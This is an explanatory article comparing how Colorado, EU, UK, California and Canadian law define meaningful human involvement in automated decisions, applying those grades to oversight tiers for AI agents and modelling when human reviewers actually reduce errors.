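# Legal grades of human involvement in automated decisions as a model for overseeing AI agents

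## Three legal grades: no human, human review, human involvement

Companies and public bodies use software to score and rank people and to recommend what to do about them. Several privacy laws grade the resulting decisions by how much a human takes part, and attach different rights to each grade. For example, an applicant asks for a $15,000 loan, and the lender's software uses the application to output a credit score and a recommendation to refuse. One lender lets the software send the refusal letter by itself. At another, a clerk clicks "confirm", just as they did for the previous two hundred recommendations. At a third, a loan officer opens the application, sees that the software has counted a debt the applicant repaid last year, and has the power to grant the loan anyway.

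Colorado has a legal name for each of these arrangements. The state's general privacy statute, the *Colorado Privacy Act* (2021), lets residents opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions to grant or deny lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health care or essential goods and services. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as economic situation, health or reliability. The Colorado Department of Law wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on 1 July 2023. They made Colorado the first US state to regulate automated decision-making under a general privacy law, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General’s Office files finalized Colorado Privacy Act rules*, 2023). The EU, the UK, California and Canada have their own tests for what the human must do.

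The Colorado regime exempts some entities and data that other privacy laws regulate, so a real lender would first have to check whether the Act applies to it. The regime also mostly excludes hiring. Employment opportunities are on the list of weighty decisions, but the statutory definition of "consumer" leaves out anyone acting as a job applicant.

### The three definitions

Rule 2.02 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (4 CCR 904-3) defines the grades. Solely automated processing is the automated processing of personal data with "no human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention". Any one of the four, even a clerk's click, takes a decision out of this grade.

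At the other end of the scale, human-involved processing requires the human to engage in "a meaningful consideration of available data used in the Processing or any output" and to have the authority to "change or influence the outcome". The authority requirement is fairly easy to meet. Influencing an outcome takes less power than changing it, so an officer who can only send a case up to a credit committee with a recommendation plausibly has enough authority. The officer also doesn't have to use that authority, and still has it after agreeing with the software ten thousand times in a row. The consideration requirement is harder to pin down because Rule 2.02 does not define "meaningful".

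Human-reviewed processing lies between the other two grades. The Department defined it as processing that a human reviews, but with less engagement than human-involved processing requires. The Department clarified that reviewing the output "with no meaningful consideration" does not amount to involvement, so the clerk's review belongs in this grade. Someone who carefully reads every page of the application but cannot change the result also belongs here, because they lack the authority that involvement requires.

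The lower boundary is less clear. If a manager looks at a lender's monthly refusal rates but never at individual applications, the lender's decisions are no longer solely automated, because the manager is overseeing them. But it is debatable whether the manager "reviews the automated processing".

The definition of human-involved processing also includes nothing about the reviewer's training or the time available for each case. The text does not settle whether "meaningful" covers them, though a lawyer could sensibly argue that it does, since a person who does not understand credit scores, or who has eight seconds for each one, can hardly consider them meaningfully.

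### From the 2022 drafts to the final text

The Department reached this wording after three drafts, which NYU's *The Arrival of 2023 U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2023) dates to 10 October 2022, 21 December 2022 and 27 January 2023. It issued the final version on 23 February 2023. The part that changed most between versions was what the human has to consider.

The Department's first draft of the *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2022) defined involvement as meaningful consideration of the available data, but not necessarily the output, plus authority over the outcome. *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Rules* (2022) required consideration of the data "and any output". The official redline of the final *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2023) shows "or" in place of "and". Under the final wording, a loan officer with authority to reverse a refusal could therefore qualify by studying only the application or only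 the score, whereas Version 2 required the officer to consider both.

| Version | What the human must meaningfully consider | Officer who studies only the application | Officer who studies only the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The data | Involved | Not involved |
| December 2022 | The data and any output | Not involved | Not involved |
| February 2023 (final) | The data or any output | Involved | Involved |

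The last cell is surprising because, under the final text, an officer who never opens the application can still count as involved. The application is the primary evidence, meaning the underlying material as distinct from the system's output about it. Whether the officer counts as involved then depends on whether their thinking about the score was meaningful. It could be meaningful if, for example, the officer knows that the scoring model misjudges self-employed people and treats a self-employed applicant's low score with suspicion. But without opening the application, that officer would have no way of noticing the repaid debt.

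The Department said only that its December revisions responded to public comments, and none of the follow-up questions it asked the public that month concerned the grades. A smaller edit in the same draft suggests an emphasis on substance over form. In the first draft, human-reviewed processing fell short of human involvement in its "level of human review", which the December draft changed to "level of human engagement".

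### What turns on the grade

The grade determines whether a company can refuse a request to opt out of profiling. Under Rule 9.03, the company must state in its privacy notice which decisions involve profiling, which categories of data the profiling uses, and what role a human plays, if any. It must also explain the profiling's logic in plain language, describe any evaluation of the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and explain how to opt out. Rule 9.04 adds that the company must offer a clear and conspicuous way to opt out at or before the time of the processing. A loan applicant therefore opts out of the scoring before any decision is made, and these provisions don't provide for a review of a refusal the lender has already sent.

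If the applicant opts out, a lender whose process is solely automated or human-reviewed must honor the request and stop the profiling as soon as feasibly possible. A lender whose process is human-involved may decline. In the first draft, a company in that position "may not take action" on the request, which could be read as forbidding it to agree. The final wording, "may decide not to take action", leaves the choice with the company.

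A company that declines owes the applicant an explanation. It must identify:

- the decision at issue
- the categories of personal data in the profiling
- the logic of the profiling, in non-technical language
- the role of meaningful human involvement
- how the company uses profiling in the decision
- the benefits and potential consequences of the decision
- how to correct or delete the data

The company can link to its privacy notice if the information is already there, and it does not have to reveal trade secrets. The first draft called for the "specific pieces" of personal data, while the final text calls only for categories. A loan applicant may now learn that the lender looked at payment history without learning which payment counted against them.

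After an opt-out, Rule 9.05 lets the company ask for consent to the profiling. Here too the Department softened its draft, which had required the request to specify which of the three grades the decision fell under. Under the final rule, the company must describe the role of human involvement, if any, but need not name the grade.

A company must write a data protection assessment before it starts profiling that carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial or physical injury, or similar harm. Rule 9.06 applies this duty to all three grades, so adding a human does not remove it. If a human takes part, the assessment must record "the degree and details" of that involvement. The company must update the assessment at least once a year if the profiling is used in important decisions, and must give it to the attorney general within thirty days of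 a request. Because a company in practice assigns its own grade when it declines an opt-out, the assessment is the obvious place to check that grade.

BSA (2023), a trade group for software companies, objected to the paperwork in the December draft but not to the grades. It complained to the attorney general that the draft added twelve profiling topics to thirteen general ones. It said the distinction between human-involved and human-reviewed processing clarified when the opt-out right applies.

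### Why the middle grade exists

Suppose a rule had only two categories, solely automated decisions and all others, and let people opt out only of the first. A lender that wanted to keep scoring people who had opted out could hire a clerk to click through the queue. Each click would move a decision into the second category without making the applicant any better off. The Department made human-reviewed processing a separate category and, for opt-outs, treated it the same as processing with no human, so hiring the clerk would not let the lender avoid the opt-outs.

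Companies have reason to look for such an exit. A newer Colorado statute on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). In its comments on that statute, CTA, the consumer technology industry's trade association, asked for guidance that an AI tool does not materially influence a decision if its output is "independently reviewed by a human with override authority". Independent review would require more than a click. However, CTA's wording includes the authority required by Colorado's older definition but has no clear equivalent of that definition's other requirement, meaningful consideration.

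### The assumption underneath

The three grades make sense only if human involvement protects people better than human review does. The Department wrote only that "increased human involvement may offer corresponding levels of Consumer protection" in its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, likewise describes the three grades as a way to account for differences in risk (FPF 2026).

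The evidence behind the Department's sentence is thin given how much depends on it. A footnote lists seven works, most of them legal or policy scholarship on accountability and due process. One analyzes racial bias in a health-care algorithm, and another, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, directly addresses how people make decisions when shown erroneous scores. The Department concluded from these works that profiling "without meaningful human intervention" is dangerous. That is a good reason to want a human somewhere in the process, but it does not establish that a human who meets the two elements of involvement will catch mistakes that a mere reviewer would miss.

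Whether the officer performs better than the clerk matters because the applicant loses the right to opt out when the officer is involved. That trade may well be fair if the officer finds the repaid debt and the clerk would have missed it. If the two perform alike, the applicant gets only an explanation in return for losing the opt-out.

Human reviewers may fail to correct errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. Legal authority to change the decision does not remove this bias. The loan officer can have the application open, with the repaid debt on page three, and full power to grant the loan, yet still follow the software's recommendation. A high number of overrides, or decisions that depart from the output, does not prove that human involvement protects people either, since reviewers also overturn correct recommendations.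 A fair test has to measure both the share of wrong outputs that the human corrects (the catch rate) and the share of correct outputs that the human wrongly changes (the false-override rate).

### Why designers of AI agents want grades like these

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools, with limited human direction. An agent clearing a backlog of refund requests might read the emails, look up the orders, issue the payments and reply to the customers, taking dozens of actions for a single complaint. Hardly anyone would want to approve each database lookup, but most companies would hesitate to let large payments go out without a person checking them. So the people who build and deploy agents need oversight tiers, which are defined levels of human participation that they assign to classes of action.

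Writing such tiers requires deciding what counts as participation. Colorado's lawyers have already done this, over three drafts and 137 written comments on the rules as a whole, and their grades fit the refund agent fairly well. A lookup that runs unattended is solely automated. For riskier steps, a designer can add an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse a proposed action before the agent carries it out. A user who presses "allow" out of habit is like the clerk, while one who checks the order history first and can change the amount is much closer to the loan officer. The software may log the same entry for both, an approval and a time, and nobody could tell from that entry alone which grade of oversight the payment received.

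## What each law asks of the human

A clerk and a loan officer can leave identical entries in a log, so a law that treats them differently has to specify something the human must have or do. Lawmakers in the EU, the UK, California, Canada and Colorado have mostly drawn on the same five conditions: the human has authority to change the outcome, sees the primary evidence, forms a judgment before seeing the output, is competent, and has enough time. No law requires all five. Almost all include authority and competence, but they rarely include time or the requirement to form a judgment before seeing the output.

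### The GDPR and the token human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the Regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, they must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

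Article 22 does not define "solely". On a literal reading, a clerk's click would be enough to take a refusal outside the article, as under Colorado's privacy rules. The EU's national data protection authorities, then sitting together as the Article 29 Working Party, rejected that reading in guidelines they finalized in February 2018. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles and have no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

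The European scheme has two grades of human involvement rather than the three in Colorado's privacy rules, because it counts what Colorado calls human-reviewed processing as "solely automated." In Europe, refusals are therefore still solely automated when a clerk confirms two hundred of them in a row.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to real reviewers in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud flagged by its software, and it argued that employees had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human contribution was little more than symbolic. One reason was that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, which in effect it was required to do. In a companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court required Ola to explain the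 fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work to drivers.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract (case C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay and supplies the score to lenders. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and maintained that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

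The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for the logic of a score it had bought and could not explain, while the agency that could explain it would not have to. Under their ruling, having a human at the lender does not automatically take the score out of Article 22. The test is how much weight the score carries in the outcome, not how diligent the officer is. But "strongly" is a matter of degree, and the court set no percentage. A lender whose officers open the files and often decide against the score has a decent argument that it does not draw strongly on it.

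### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Parliament thus put into statute roughly what EU authorities had put only into guidelines. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation what does and does not qualify.

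The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already explained much of what this involves in guidance on AI and data protection that predates the Act. Reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need actual influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They also have to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other relevant factors into account. An officer who reads only the score would fail the last two requirements, however carefully they thought about it.

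Whether human involvement is meaningful matters less in UK law than it used to. The 2025 Act lets organizations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on a wider range of legal grounds, as long as they tell the person, allow representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If an ordinary lender's human review is found to be token, the lender now mainly has to provide these safeguards, whereas before the decision itself could have been unlawful.

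### California's three-part test

California put the human into the definition of the technology. Its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act govern "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT, only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts, and the reviewer must satisfy all of them:

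- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The middle item in California's list requires the human to review the output and other relevant information, while Colorado's final privacy rules use "or". A California loan officer who studies the score but never opens the application has not reviewed the other relevant information, so the lender's software is ADMT. California's authority requirement is also stricter than Colorado's, because the power only to influence the outcome is probably not enough.

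The competence requirement, by contrast, covers only the officer's ability to use the tool. An officer has to understand what a score of 580 means and how to use it, but none of the three parts requires the officer to be good at lending.

A business that meets the test is exempt from California's ADMT rules for that system. It does not have to give the applicant a pre-use notice, an opt-out, or access to information about how the software produced the output. This is a broad exemption to rest on the business's own assessment of its staff. Under the Colorado Privacy Act, a company whose officers are involved must still explain to the applicant why it declined an opt-out. Businesses must comply with the California rules from 1 January 2027, although companies below the state's size and data thresholds are exempt.

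### Canada grades the stakes first

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private lenders. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as systems that replace it, so a department can't avoid it by adding a human. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called an algorithmic impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact whose effects are brief and easy to reverse, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact and irreversible effects.

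Under the Directive, the system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Training requirements also increase with the level, and staff at the upper levels must complete courses on the system.

This is the closest equivalent in the law to an oversight tier, because the stakes of a decision determine how much human participation it gets. But apart from training, the Directive sets few requirements for the quality of that participation. It doesn't specify which evidence the official must open or how long they should spend on it, so a hurried official who signs every recommendation at Level III has still formally made the final decision.

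### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the system more than the decision. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include credit scoring, screening job applicants and assessing eligibility for public benefits. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

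These conditions concern what the human must be able to do. The loan officer must be able to override the score, but Article 14 does not require the officer to open the application before agreeing with it. A provider could build a fully compliant system and sell it to a bank whose staff accept every output.

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act also partly reflects the rule that human judgment should come before the system's output. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if, for example, it only improves the result of a completed human activity, or detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment. Systems that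 profile people do not qualify, so a lender cannot use the exemption for credit scoring.

Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Colorado's 2026 Act: did the output matter?

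Colorado's second attempt to regulate automated decisions is a separate statute from its privacy law. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to a law firm's summary, ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). It replaced an AI Act passed in 2024 that never took effect.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) broadly, as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers, as well as tools that only prepare material for a person to look at, for example by summarizing, translating or organizing it. The Act covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Unlike the Colorado Privacy Act, it includes job applicants.

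The main test is whether the technology "materially influences" the decision. Its output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a negligible one) in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. If the output meets this test, the company must give notice beforehand and an explanation after an adverse outcome, and the person can correct wrong data and request human review of the decision.

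The 2024 law covered any output that assisted in a decision and could alter it. As ZwillGen points out, the new wording requires an actual effect. That test is narrower, but an actual effect is hard to prove. Showing that the score affected a refusal requires knowing what the officer would have decided without it, which the officer often doesn't know.

Human involvement has no fixed weight in this test. ZwillGen notes that the Act, unlike California's regulations, does not categorically exclude decisions that a human reviews. A company whose reviewers look at every output alongside the inputs and apply their own judgment might still argue that the output has no material influence. Human involvement is then evidence of how the software affected the outcome, and its strength depends on how the review works in practice.

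### Two standards in August 2026

The legislature let the attorney general clarify the test with presumptions and examples. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two versions in its August notice and asked the public to choose between them.

Under both versions, an output would be presumed to materially influence a decision if it met three conditions: it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision (or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and it was consistent with the outcome. The presumption applied only to certain kinds of output, such as a rank, score, recommendation or threshold. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* gave the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

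The versions differed in what counted as negligible and in how a company could rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is a negligible factor | Its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, and the presence of bigger factors does not make it so | It was not a substantial factor, for example because independent information played a significantly larger role |
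| Evidence that could rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average; other persuasive proof of independent judgment | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome fitted that information, and the decision-maker had the authority and the subject knowledge to decide on it |

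Suppose a loan officer sees a low score, opens the application, finds that the applicant's debts exceed their income, and refuses the loan. The lender has a good case under Standard 2, because the officer read something substantial besides the score that supported refusal, and had the power and knowledge to act on it. The lender's case would be much weaker under Standard 1, because the officer saw the score first and agreed with it. A note of the officer's own view, written before the score appeared on the screen, would help most.

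Only Standard 1 mentioned the order of events. It reflected a concern that a person who has already seen a score will be influenced by it when reading the rest of the file, which makes reading every page weaker evidence than it seems. Under Standard 2, reading the file counted as good evidence. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, Standard 2 would be easier to satisfy given how companies work now, and the choice between the standards mainly determined how difficult rebuttal would be.

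### What the Department chose

The Department issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice of Standard 2. Crenshaw said the draft also recognized consistently applied hard cut-offs and "other contemporaneous evidence" as grounds for rebuttal. The draft kept both the presumption and the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome.

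The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main passages. Rule 6.2 presumes that an output materially influences a decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer (the company using the system) reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut this, an employer can offer evidence that the person who decided:

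- made an independent review of substantial information other than the output
- had the authority to conduct that review
- had the subject-matter expertise for it
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do it

A decision that went against the output is also relevant evidence.

The item on time is new since August. It could be the most demanding of the four, because software often records how long a page stays open. An employer whose recruiter cleared two hundred candidates in an hour, at eighteen seconds each, would struggle to show that the recruiter had time for an independent review.

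In the rules' worked example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate, and also looks at each candidate's AI score. Under Rule 6.3 the score "is still presumed to have had a Material Influence", because the manager saw it during the decision. The manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the manager has no evidence to rebut it.

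In the example, the presumption arises even if the manager does good work. The employer can use that work to rebut the presumption afterwards, but only if someone kept a record of it. An employer with excellent interviewers and no interview notes could end up in the same position as one that hires straight off the list. In practice, this pushes employers toward documentation, which may or may not go with better decisions.

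It is unclear whether the adopted presumption keeps the August condition that the output match the outcome. Staney describes an output about a person and a review by the deployer, but does not mention that condition. A contrary decision is listed among the rebuttal evidence, which would make sense if the Department had dropped the condition. But August's Standard 1 also made agreement part of the presumption and disagreement a way to rebut it, so the list does not settle the question. If the Department did drop the condition, the presumption is wider than before, because it also applies to a manager who saw the score and rejected it.

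### The arguments from business and consumer groups

The Chamber's main complaint was that the presumption covers even a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. In Crenshaw's view, the draft therefore "conflates correlation with causation" and penalizes accuracy. The objection has some merit. Suppose the software gets 95 of every 100 applications right, and so does an officer who has never seen its output. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on about 90 of the 100 without either influencing the other, so agreement alone is poor evidence that the score affected the decision.

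The company can rebut a presumption, though, and it holds nearly all the evidence about what its reviewers did. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what an officer was thinking. Crenshaw proposed to strike the agreement condition and use the rebuttal factors (authority, subject knowledge, independent review, the ability to modify or reject the result) as the test. That would bring Colorado much closer to California. The Chamber also wanted the Department to confirm that fixed if-then rules set by humans, such as an eligibility threshold, are not covered ADMT.

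In its July *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), CCIA, which represents technology companies, objected that Colorado's threshold of any "non-de minimis factor" is significantly lower than California's, which is replacing or substantially replacing a human decision. It asked for rules that tighten Colorado's threshold.

Lenders were more concerned about having enough time to comply. AFSA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), from a trade association for consumer lenders, warned that businesses could have two months or less to build compliance programs once the requirements were settled. It said human review would require qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and documentation, among other things. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups also raised the timing problem at the hearing on 26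 October, along with possible conflicts with existing laws. The Department had told companies that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

Consumer advocates wanted the rules to be stronger. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy research center in Washington, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in praising the Department for using its rulemaking power to protect consumers. The three groups filed further comments in October, and EPIC sent a lawyer, Kara Williams, to testify at the hearing.

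In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, describes making a more specific request. Thornhill asked for records, made at the time of the decision, of what the human decision-maker actually considered, and for companies to give reasons specific to the decision. An applicant who is told they were rejected because their record shows four months of experience and the minimum is twelve can check the record or dispute the rule, whereas a reason such as "employment information" gives them nothing they can use. The request for records fits the adopted scheme well, since an employer would also need such records to rebut the presumption.

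### Where the Colorado rules stand

Staney reported on 3 December 2026 that the attorney general had adopted the rules but that they were not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Before suing, the office must give a company sixty days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, counted separately for each consumer, and at $50,000 if the violation involves an elderly person.

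Nobody faces those penalties for now. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law, and enforcement has been on hold since (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney reports that the court-ordered pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The Act's obligations would still begin on 1 January 2027, but they would not be enforced until the pause ends.

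### One workflow, different grades

Suppose the hiring manager from Colorado's example works for a company that both states regulate, knows how to read the AI scores, studies the work samples, holds the interviews and is free to pick anyone. California counts this as human involvement, so the scoring software is not ADMT and the ADMT rules do not apply. Colorado presumes the software is covered, and the company must produce evidence to rebut that presumption. Zweifel-Keegan calls the two thresholds "vastly different", and in this case the difference is largely in who has to prove what.

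If each law applied to the lender, the results would vary even more for a loan officer who thinks hard about the score but never opens the application. Under the Colorado Privacy Act's rules, this officer can count as involved. In California, the officer fails the test because they ignored the other relevant information. Under the EU guidelines, the officer has not considered all the relevant data, so the refusal is probably still solely automated. Under Colorado's 2026 Act, the lender could not show any independent review of substantial information. A Canadian federal official who worked the same way at Level III would satisfy the requirement that a human make the final decision.

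"A human was involved" has no fixed legal meaning, so a designer who uses the phrase for an AI agent has to specify which conditions it includes. The table shows how each law, together with its rules or official guidance, treats the five conditions. In the last row, the conditions are evidence that a company can use to rebut the presumption. A company does not break the law by failing to meet them, but the law may then cover its system.

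| Law | Authority | Primary evidence | Judgment before output | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | To change the decision | All relevant data | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| UK 2025 Act | To go against the output | Input data and other relevant factors | Not in the Act | Yes | Not in the Act |
| California ADMT rules | To make or change the decision | Other relevant information, as well as the output | Not specified | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Not specified |
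| Canada's Directive, Levels III and IV | Human makes the final decision | Not specified | Not specified | Training courses | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard, override or stop | Not specified | Only in an exemption closed to profiling | Competence and training | Not specified |
| Colorado Privacy Act rules | To change or influence the outcome | The data or the output | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
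| Colorado 2026 Act, adopted rules | To conduct an independent review | Substantial information other than the output | Only in Standard 1, which the Department did not choose | Subject-matter expertise | Time reasonably necessary |

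## How to measure whether a reviewer catches errors

A lender can ensure that its officers have the authority, evidence, competence and time to review decisions and still not know whether they improve those decisions. The EU's data protection supervisor sets a harder standard in a paper on human oversight, which calls oversight effective if human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Checking for that impact requires measuring how often the system is wrong, how often the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and how often the reviewer changes a correct one to a wrong one.

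### The break-even condition

Let p be the error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. If each decision is a yes or a no, such as whether to grant a loan, reversing a wrong output always corrects it, and reversing a right output always introduces an error.

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is p. With review, it is the errors the reviewer missed, p(1 − c), plus the errors the reviewer introduced, (1 − p)f. Review lowers the number of errors only if

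p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f < p, which simplifies to pc > (1 − p)f.

In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be right.

Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 loan decisions and 80 of them are wrong. An officer reviews them all, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 5% of the correct ones. The officer fixes 24 errors but creates 46, because the 5% applies to 920 decisions. Review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 80 to 102.

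Rearranging the condition gives c/f > (1 − p)/p. The right-hand side is 920/80, so the catch rate has to be at least 11.5 times the false-override rate for the lender to break even. This officer's ratio is only 6, so they would have to catch 57.5% of the errors or cut their false-override rate to about 2.6%.

The required ratio rises as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil.

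| Error rate of the system | Break-even ratio of c to f | Highest tolerable f if the reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 2.6% |
| 4% | 24 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |

If a lender buys better software and keeps the same officers, the officers' review can therefore go from useful to harmful even if they work as carefully as before.

### Adding costs

The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Let A be the harm from the error a good override removes, B the harm from the error a bad override creates, and k the cost of reviewing one case, all measured in the same units. Review is worthwhile only if pcA > (1 − p)fB + k.

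Suppose a loan that defaults costs $6,000, and refusing a good applicant costs the lender and the applicant $2,000 between them. If all 1,000 outputs were approvals, the same officer would stop 24 bad loans, saving $144,000, and turn away 46 good applicants, costing $92,000. The net gain is $52,000 before the cost of reviewing, so the reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than $52, even though they increase the number of errors. If all 1,000 outputs were refusals, the officer's changes would save $48,000 and cost $276,000. A lender should therefore measure c and f separately for approvals and refusals. It also has to decide whose losses to count, because leaving out the applicant's would understate the cost of wrongful refusals.

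*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worthwhile if q < 1 − r − k/L, where q is the chance that the output is correct, r is the error rate left after review and L is the loss per error. Replacing r with p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f gives the condition above for the case where costs are equal. The paper is theoretical and does not measure any reviewers, but it recommends recording false acceptances and false corrections separately.

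It also considers sending people only the outputs in which the software has low confidence. Suppose 64 of the lender's 80 errors fall among 200 outputs that the software marks as uncertain. The break-even ratio for those 200 is 136/64, or about 2.1, which the officer easily beats. If the officer reviews only those outputs, he or she fixes about 19 errors and creates about 7, so the total falls from 80 to about 68. This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its errors, and if the officer does as well on the uncertain cases, which may well be harder, as on the rest.

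### Skepticism is not the same as skill

An officer can raise their catch rate by overriding more often, but their false-override rate will rise too. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyzes oversight with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology. The theory separates a person's ability to distinguish between right and wrong outputs from their readiness to act on a suspicion.

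In the theory's standard model, a reviewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another, equally wide but centered higher, for wrong ones. An officer with a 30% catch rate and a 5% false-override rate has only a modest ability to tell the two apart. To minimize errors, they should override only when very sure. They would then catch about 5% of the wrong outputs and override about 0.3% of the right ones, correcting four errors per 1,000 decisions and introducing three. On this model, authority to overrule the software barely improves the lender's accuracy until the officer gets better at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. Access to the application, knowledge of lending and enough time might make that possible.

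### Agreement and override rates

Companies can easily count how often reviewers agree with the software, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. In the 1,000-loan example, a perfect reviewer would override all 80 errors and nothing else, for an agreement rate of 92%. The officer who creates 46 errors overrides the software 70 times, for an agreement rate of 93%. If the system made no mistakes, a diligent reviewer would agree every time, just as an idle one does.

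*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". Over a long run of cases, a complete lack of overrides is a sensible warning sign, though the operator could also be checking carefully and finding no errors. In a run of only 20 cases, a machine with an 8% error rate has about a one-in-five chance of making no errors.

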